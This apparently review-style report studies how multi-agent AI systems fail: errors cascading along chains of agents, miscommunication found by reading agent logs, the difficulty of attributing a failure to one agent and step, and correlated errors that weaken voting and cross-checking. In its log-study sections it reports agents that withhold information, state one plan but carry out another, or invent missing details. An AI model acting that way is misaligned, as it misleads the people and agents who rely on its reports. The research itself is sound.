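| Programming (PythonIO) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
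| School exams (AGIEval) | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o filled every role, the later stages brought no net improvement on two of the three question sets. When different and mostly stronger models filled the later roles, they repaired many of the planner's errors, and the final error rate was far lower than the planner's.

The mixed chain probably did so well because the executor and critic could both see the original question, so Gemini could solve it afresh. The last column shows that the chain did no better than Gemini alone. Agents in real organisations often receive only the previous agent's output, which would make errors harder to repair.

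Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also followed natural errors, but in written answers on ten topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content.

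On average, errors diminished along the chain. The hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected versions of earlier errors, 19.4% were weaker versions, and 21.3% remained errors. Only 7.3% became worse, and this happened more often at the first handoff (8.9%) than at the second (5.6%).

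Factual accuracy nevertheless fell slightly in the longer chains, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Some of the apparent improvement came from agents deleting 11.4% of the claims. In another 3.8% of cases, they spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. A chain like this may produce an answer that looks safer but contains less information.

The fall in the score could partly reflect a switch to a model that hallucinates less. Each model's average scores exactly match those for one position, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third.

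Another test, which varied the order of the models, helps separate the two explanations. Three-agent chains ending with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338. The second pair is still below a single agent's score of 0.417, so seeing earlier answers probably helped GPT-5.3. But Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that errors grew when LLaMA wrote a reliable first answer and the other models rewrote it. Adding an agent is most likely to help when the new agent is better at the task than the one before it.

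### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to have each agent review its own message before sending it. Xie and colleagues compared this with a program that checks messages between agents. The program uses a small language model to split each message into single claims, then compares these with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program blocks the message and sends it back with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

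There are three settings for handling claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The light setting passes them on with a warning, the selective setting verifies those from influential agents, and the full setting verifies them all. Xie and colleagues also tested a guard that judges whole messages and one that restricts which agent may act next. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines its cost.

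| Remedy | Final work free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checks, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, selective | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checks, full | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control of which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Even the average for self-review overstates how well it works, because it includes plainly worded claims that rarely spread anyway. Against claims disguised as policy or security fixes, self-review kept only 1% to 19% of runs clean. The last two remedies stopped many errors but usually stopped the work as well. Claim checks were better at removing the bad part of a message and keeping the rest.

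The light setting looks like the best value, since the full one costs almost three times as much for five more percentage points. Letting the program detect bad claims but not block them barely helped. Only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. These results also depend on having a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own store of facts for the experiment, and a company would need one that covers its own business.

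Another approach is to find the agent that most needs help, which Yu and colleagues did with a method called REPA. They disabled selected agents' functions, then restored the original instructions of one agent chosen by REPA. Accuracy rose from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the intact system's 0.32. In a separate test, they gave retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The questions in that test contained no planted errors, so the result shows that better evidence improves answers but doesn't show that it can stop a cascade already under way.

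In the 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues recommend checking outputs at each handoff, either with fixed rules or with a separate model, and comparing the final result with the user's original request. Structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text, make these checks easier. They also recommend saving the state of a long task at intervals so that its owner can roll the agents back to the last good point. Rolling back restores the agents' records but doesn't cancel a rush order that a supplier has already accepted, so the check on the forecast would have to come before the procurement agent buys anything.

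## Studies of agent logs: how communication between agents fails

A check at a handoff can catch a wrong forecast, such as 105,000 units. Communication failures are often harder to catch because every message may be true. Researchers therefore study them mostly by reading the logs of whole runs, looking for the point where one agent's actions stopped matching what another agent knew.

### The forms a communication failure takes

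Agents can misunderstand each other when a word has two meanings. One agent reported that a damaged substation was "stable", and another announced that it was fixed. Reid and colleagues attribute the misreading to the agents' different fields. In engineering, "stable" can describe equipment that is still too fragile for a full load. The second agent worked from crisis-communication templates, where the word means that the problem is over. Neither agent had an obvious reason to check what the word meant.

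Other messages are incomplete. The instruction "set the counter", for example, leaves out which counter to set and what value to give it. A person would probably ask, but a language model may make up the missing details and carry on.

Sometimes the sender has the missing detail and doesn't pass it on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a supervising agent wanted a second agent to log in to a phone service. The second agent had access to the service's username format rules but didn't tell the supervisor, which kept supplying the wrong kind of username. The supervisor never asked why the logins kept failing, and the task failed.

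An agent can also receive a clear message and ignore or forget it, especially during a long run, because models tend to give more weight to recent text. Occasionally a model treats a limit as an order. Reid and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which was instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It appeared to take this as a directive to be politically incorrect.

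Two further forms of communication failure are less obviously about messages. An agent may state one plan and carry out another, misleading any agent that relied on the first. For example, a scheduling agent might say it will book a morning appointment, then book an afternoon one after a second agent has told the customer to come in the morning. A group can also drift from its task over many exchanges, as when agents asked to shorten a leaflet end up redesigning it.

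### Fourteen types of failure in 1,600 logs

Cemri and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to count such failures. They began with 150 traces (records of the messages and actions in finished runs), which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The project involved six expert annotators and used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories, describe what they see in each case, group similar descriptions, and continue until new cases stop producing new groups. This produced MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in three groups.

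To check that different people would apply the list in the same way, the researchers compared annotators' labels using Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random but kept their usual frequency of "yes" and "no". The correction matters because most types of failure are absent from most runs, so two careless annotators who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time. If annotators agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. Cemri and colleagues also reported a kappa of 0.88, which is high but based on only 15 traces.

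Reading long logs by hand is slow, so the researchers then gave the list, with definitions and examples, to OpenAI's o1 language model. Its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77. They used it to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and general office-style work. The table shows how the recorded failures divided among the 14 types.

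| Group | Type of failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
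| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking of results | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part of the work | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

The six types of misalignment add up to 32.35%. An earlier version of the study gave 36.94%, and later work, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), repeats that figure. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues cite the study as finding that roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents, and they count communication failures among the most common in practice.

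That reading slightly overstates the role of communication, because the largest type in the group, acting against one's own stated reasoning, can also happen to an agent that works alone. Without it, the group's share falls to about 19%. The three types that most clearly concern messages (not asking, withholding and ignoring) together make up 9.55%. But the count of withheld information is probably too low, since a judge can easily overlook a message that nobody sent.

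The percentages are also shares of the failures found, and one run can contain several failures. They don't give the chance that a run will fail because of poor communication. Cemri and colleagues found some of the 14 types in runs that succeeded, so finding a type in a failed run doesn't prove it caused the failure.

The models studied came from the older GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen 2.5 and CodeLlama families, released between 2023 and early 2025. Models have since become much better at long tasks, which should reduce some types of failure, such as repeated steps and lost history, more than others. The list of types is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than the figures for each type's share of failures.

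### What simple repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmers and reviewers. The researchers first rewrote the agents' instructions so that, for example, only a senior agent could end a discussion. Next they made the work repeat in a loop until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, or until a set number of rounds had passed.

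For AG2, a general framework, they used a team of agents that solves school mathematics problems. The better instructions added a section on verifying the answer. In the new arrangement, one agent reasoned through the problem, one wrote code for it and one verified the result. Only the verifying agent could end the discussion.

| System and test | Original | Better instructions | New arrangement |
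|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The gain of 15.6 percentage points on the small programs amounts to only five more working programs out of 32, and 19 still failed. For AG2 with GPT-4, the new arrangement helped much less than better instructions did. Cemri and colleagues conclude that quick fixes like these are not enough and that reliable teams need deeper design changes.

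The experiment shows that a team's organisation affects its results when the model stays the same. It is weaker evidence about communication, because each repair changed several things at once and many of the changes were to roles and checking.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

A classification describes what kind of thing went wrong. To fix a system, an engineer also needs to know which agent went wrong and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this failure attribution and give it an exact definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τₜ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step t had acted correctly. Step t is a decisive error if

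Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts, and the agent that took it is the one responsible.

In the substation example, the second blackout would not have happened if the grid agent had written "stabilised, but not ready for full load", or if the other agent had asked what "stable" meant before telling residents to use power normally. Both steps are decisive, so the rule assigns the failure to the grid agent because it wrote first, even though its message was correct in its own field. An engineer who followed the rule would rewrite the grid agent's instructions and might never teach the other agent to ask.

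Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark the responsible agent and step in each. The experts were unsure about some cases and disagreed about others. The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error.

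The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and accuracy fell as logs grew longer. Models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not solve the problem. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report accuracy generally below 10% for leading reasoning models, so they trained a small model for the task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that the small model's training examples came from replaying failed runs with a step changed and from planting faults in runs. These methods establish the cause of a failure more firmly than reading a log does.

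The two scores measure different things. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a team of three where one agent does most of the work, a method that named that agent every time would score well on identifying the agent.

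Newer systems do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on the part of Zhang and colleagues' collection in which an algorithm designed the teams. The table shows how often a system built on the model Opus 5 found the exact step for each form of the record it received. An influence graph maps how steps in the run affected one another.

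| Form of the record | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Structured log | 48.8% |
| Influence graph | 52.0% |
| Influence graph adapted to the run and explored by an agent | 55.2% |

The previous best on these cases was 51.6%. The full method named the right agent in 71.2% of cases and came within three steps of the error in 84%. These figures cover only part of the collection, so they can't be compared directly with the original 14.2%. Still, the score on raw logs suggests that much of the progress came from better models, with the new form of the record adding about nine points. An engineer could use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but it names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, too often to settle which department's agent was to blame.

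*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* notes that most methods also leave out an explicit description of which agents can communicate with which, working mainly from the trace. Without that description, a judge may blame an agent for ignoring a fact that could never have reached it.

### Failures that logs don't explain

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why attribution fails: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They think the first two call for better record-keeping.

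That seems too hopeful for the second. Zhang and colleagues' methods had access to the logs and still mostly failed to find the step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws the stricter conclusion that a complete record does not establish why a run failed. One agent may introduce a planning error, a second may act sensibly on the resulting bad data, and a third may expose the problem when it runs a test. The log will show the failure at the third agent. If the attribution is weak, a detailed log can make the wrong explanation look precise.

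Some communication failures hardly appear in the messages. An agent that misreads a word may reply as if it had understood, and a message that should have been sent but wasn't leaves no entry in the log. In 2025 Reid and colleagues suggested two ways to look for these failures. One is to have a language model examine each agent's written reasoning at the moment the run went wrong. In the substation case, the reasoning of the agent that wrote the announcement might show that it took "stable" to mean "fully resolved". The other is to ask an agent to describe the current state of the task and compare its answer with the other agents' answers.

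Both methods depend on what a model writes about itself, and its written reasoning doesn't always match what it does next. The follow-up report recommends a related precaution, interpretation logging, in which the system records each message along with what each agent inferred from it. An investigator could then see where an invented detail first appeared.

Experiments can test explanations inferred from logs. Reid and colleagues propose simulating the power-cut scenario with different message wordings and length limits, and measuring how often a second blackout follows. They also suggest removing a communication channel, much as Yang and colleagues do in their review of security research.

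### Structured handoffs and requests for clarification

The most direct way to keep a receiving agent from guessing a detail is to make it ask. Earlier studies cited by Reid and colleagues found that explicitly instructing models to seek clarification can help them do so. But this works only if the agent notices that something is unclear. The agent that read "stable" as "fixed" had an interpretation that made sense to it, so it might not have asked even if told to ask when in doubt.

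Ordinary software can check whether the sender of a structured handoff has filled in every field, so the handoff doesn't rely on the agent noticing that something is missing. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who tells a company chatbot, "Need to fly to Sydney next week", and asks for two nights at a hotel near a conference. The chatbot looks up the dates and the venue and passes the job to a booking agent.

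If the chatbot sends a plain-text request, it can repeat everything the contractor said and still cause a mistake. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, because most are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

With a structured handoff, the form has fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two are empty, so the booking agent tells the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor, and books the flight only when the form is complete.

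The form helps because a program can detect an empty field far more easily than a missing sentence. The chatbot could still guess and fill in the head-office airport, but a rule that it may enter only what the traveller has stated or confirmed would prevent this. The form also can't prompt a question about anything its designer left out, such as a need for wheelchair assistance.

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures. They cite engineers at the software company GitHub, who blamed failures in multi-agent work on "missing structure, not model capability", but give no figure for how many failures structured handoffs prevent. Structure alone may not prevent agents from withholding information. HyperAgent, one of the frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied, already divides messages into two fields, and they still found a case of withheld information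 in its logs. An agent can leave information out of a broad field as easily as out of a paragraph. The grid agent would have needed a narrower field, such as a yes-or-no entry for whether the substation can carry a full load.

Cemri and colleagues' list of failures comes from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with separate owners and private information, and finds that the list only partly applies to them. Some failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, no longer arise, but there are new ones, such as not discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

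Even a complete form can mislead. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee from a supplier's agent with three fields: item "coffee", delivery date "03-07-2026" and quantity "18". The buyer wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. Every field is filled in and correctly formatted, so nothing prompts the software to stop the order.

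An unambiguous date format and a separate field for the unit would prevent this mistake, but somebody has to foresee each difference. Reid and colleagues therefore advise the organisations to agree on what important terms mean, even apparently simple ones such as "delivery" and "authorise payment". They also recommend joint tests, in which the firms could place a trial order and compare what each agent understood before any coffee is shipped.

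## Comparisons of many models: how shared errors defeat redundancy

The coffee order went wrong because two agents interpreted the same fields differently, so comparing their interpretations would have revealed the mistake. In a monoculture, the agents can all misjudge a case in the same way, and comparing their answers then won't reveal the mistake.

Reid and colleagues give the example of five agents that look for financial fraud. One monitors transactions, one analyses patterns, one scores risk, one checks compliance and one generates alerts. All five run on versions of the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that this model consistently misclassifies, so every agent misses it. Because all five agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate, and the fraud continues until human auditors notice.

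In mid-2025 this was largely a theoretical concern, as the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* acknowledges. Researchers have since measured how often models fail together.

### What a vote among five agents is worth

Suppose each fraud agent classifies 80% of transactions correctly and the company follows the majority. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another no more likely. The probability that at least three of the five are right is then

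10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five right answers, and the 10 and the 5 count the combinations of agents that could be right. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the five agents always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Error correlation, written r, is 0 when agents err independently and 1 when they are always wrong on the same cases. Most groups fall somewhere in between. For example, r is 0.6 if all five agents give one shared answer in 60% of cases and err independently in the other 40%. The shared answer is right 80% of the time and the majority of independent answers is right 94.2% of the time, so the majority is right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.942 ≈ 85.7% of the time overall.

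| | Independent errors | Mixture, correlation 0.6 | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 99.9% | 83.6% | 80.0% |

Correlated errors reduce the reliability of unanimous verdicts the most. Five matching answers are almost certainly right if the agents are independent, but in the mixture about one unanimous verdict in six is wrong. A manager who saw all five agents agree would probably not check further.

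### The effective number of independent agents

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of agents, r is the average error correlation between pairs of them, and N − 1 is the number of other agents each agent can share errors with. N_eff is the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the N agents do. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging N independent estimates divides their variance (a measure of random error) by N, but if the errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by N_eff.

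For the five fraud agents with a correlation of 0.6, N_eff is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding agents soon stops helping, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/r.

| Number of agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The effective number is a useful summary, but it doesn't fix how well a vote will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail at once. To see why, suppose two teams, each with three agents, A, B and C, face four cases.

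| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong agents in the red team | A, B | A, C | B, C | none |
| Wrong agents in the blue team | A | B | C | A, B, C |

In both teams, each agent is wrong in half the cases and any two agents are both wrong in one case out of four, as they would be if their errors were independent. The formula therefore gives both teams an effective number of 3. But the red team's majority is right in one of the four cases, while the blue team's is right in three. Only the blue team has a case that every agent gets wrong.

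If every model gets the same questions wrong, and those questions make up a share β of the total, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In Chen's test of 67 models on competition mathematics, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the share predicted from the pairwise correlations, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

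### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

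These percentages show that when two models fail on the same question, comparing their answers often won't expose the failure, though they don't show how often both fail. The same problem arises when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Copies of a single model share even more errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The market price combined their bets into a group forecast. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a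 difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

The agents could see the market price, so they might have influenced one another. But when Begin and colleagues ran agents separately, using four small models from different developers, copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68. The average between different models was 0.40, and at that level ten agents would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.

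Copies of a model can share errors even though chance affects each answer, because some questions are harder for the model than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that a large vote among copies settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a fraud-detection agent is asked about the same fraudulent transaction 100 times and answers "fraud" 60 times and "legitimate" 40 times. A majority vote gives the right answer despite the 40 mistakes. If the agent instead answers "legitimate" 60 times, a large vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though 40 of the 100 answers were correct.

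*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) separates these two kinds of error in 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Using more copies would average out the chance errors, but different models mostly erred in the same direction.

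Larger and better models show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the first five accounted for most of that. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

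Legal questions usually have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by people with legal training. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the votes in both studies with the best single model.

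| Study | Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The joint vote of the 15 legal models still beat their average accuracy of about 75% by almost ten points. But if 15 models of that ability had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

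At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. Each question had four options, so if all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into the 98.4% figure when they conclude that the collective "knows" the answer. It gives little idea of how much knowledge a better way of combining the answers could recover.

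### What predicts shared failure

Kim and colleagues found that using models from different companies reduces shared errors a little. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar features, and a shared architecture (the underlying design of the network) added about 8 more. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only 2 points. Chen also found small differences on a mix of standard tests, where the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families.

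Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models shared more wrong answers, even after accounting for company and design. One possible reason is that good models no longer make simple mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with a plausible wrong answer. The models an organisation would most like to use as checkers may therefore be the least independent.

Manrique and colleagues likewise report that models grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers counted all matching answers, including correct ones. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake, so this grouping is weaker evidence about shared errors.

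Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers argue that the training draws every copy towards the same favoured answers. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so leaving it out would be a poor remedy.

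In a September 2026 study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a more general predictor of shared errors. They tried to measure how differently two models produce text, regardless of what the text means, using ordinary data compression. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share structure, such as the same order of points or the same way of building a joke. The researchers repeated the measurement with the characters of each answer shuffled, to remove the effect of length and character frequencies.

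They calculated this measure from answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked whether it predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Models that wrote more differently from each other shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, even after the researchers accounted for ability and differences in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers held the way of producing text fixed. A company that chose its five fraud agents because their explanations sounded different could therefore still find that all five have the same blind spot.

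### Debate among similar models

Before most of these measurements, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble when similar models discuss a question. In their model of debate, every agent answers, reads all the answers and then answers again. An agent interprets the question through some underlying idea θ, and gives each possible idea a weight proportional to

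P(θ) · P(question | θ) · ∏ⱼ P(answerⱼ | θ).

The final product includes every answer from the previous round, so each answer counts as separate evidence. Suppose an answer is twice as likely under a misconception as under the truth. If five agents give that answer, the odds in favour of the misconception are multiplied by 2⁵, or 32, even if all five learned the answer from the same training data.

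Estornell and Liu proved that, as the number of identical agents grows, another round of debate becomes less likely to change the leading idea. They also proved that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The proofs simplify how language models work by assuming that an agent's answer depends only on the idea it infers and on its own settings. In tests with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, agents did tend to repeat the majority's answer. Experiments on peer pressure have since studied the majority's influence directly, but agents share the misconception before any discussion starts.

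Their remedy was, between rounds, to keep the answers that differed most and those most relevant to the question, and to have a model look for and correct misconceptions. With six GPT-3.5 agents, this raised accuracy from 74% to 79% on school-level questions and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic.

### Mixing models as a remedy

Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy, and the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Tieman and Markou found a smaller gain from choosing groups of five models that produce text in different ways. Under majority vote, these groups gave slightly more right answers than equally able groups and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). In both studies, using more varied models removed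 only a small part of the errors.

Some reported gains are larger. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents on a mixture of models beat eight on the best single model by 14.28 points on a test of formal logic, but that is the largest gain, from a single test. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the maximum number of independent agents a debating team could be worth, however many agents joined. Mixing three model families raised this ceiling from 1.2–1.7 to 1.8–2.9, depending on the test.

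Mixing models can also reduce accuracy if some of them are weak. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Weaker models outvoted the strong one. In Estornell and Liu's ordinary debates, no mixed team beat a team made up only of its better model. On arithmetic, six GPT-3.5 agents scored 88%, but a team of three GPT-3.5 agents and three weaker Mistral agents scored 56%.

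The benefit of using different models depends largely on how the organisation combines their answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a diverse team did far better than a uniform one when a judge selected the best answer, but had no advantage under majority vote. With a good judge, one correct agent can be enough, so a weak model may be worth including if it is occasionally right where the others fail. The study found some early evidence that adding a cheaper, weaker model can improve results. The judge may then be a weak point, especially if it shares the agents' blind spot.

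Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more diverse pair of checkers may barely improve safety. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but choosing checkers that each accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

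Gorbett and colleagues measured an even smaller effect. They tested 15 models with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An organisation choosing a second checker should therefore consider its accuracy before its model family.

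This strengthens the case for standardising on one good model. Each additional model takes resources to maintain and needs its own tests, and Reid and colleagues note that an organisation that uses separate models gives up some predictability. In the mixture described earlier, five agents that are each right 80% of the time reach 85.7% by voting. A single agent that is right 88% of the time does better and runs once instead of five times.

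Standardising on one model is a weaker choice where a single undetected failure would do great harm, because every copy may fail at the same time. Teams that standardise can still add variety without the expense of using other models. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words had a similar effect on correlation but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

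A check that doesn't rely on a language model may add more independence than either. The Gradient Institute recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside judges with different training. In the fraud example, a rule could hold any large payment to a new account until a person approved it. The fraudsters' wording wouldn't affect the rule, although they could respond by sending smaller payments.

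### What benchmark errors can't show about agents at work

The format of a test can hide shared failure. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none that every model got wrong with them. Agents at work rarely get a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they all fail. But wrong answers can also vary more without options, and if they are scattered enough, a vote can pick the right answer even when fewer than half the agents gave it.

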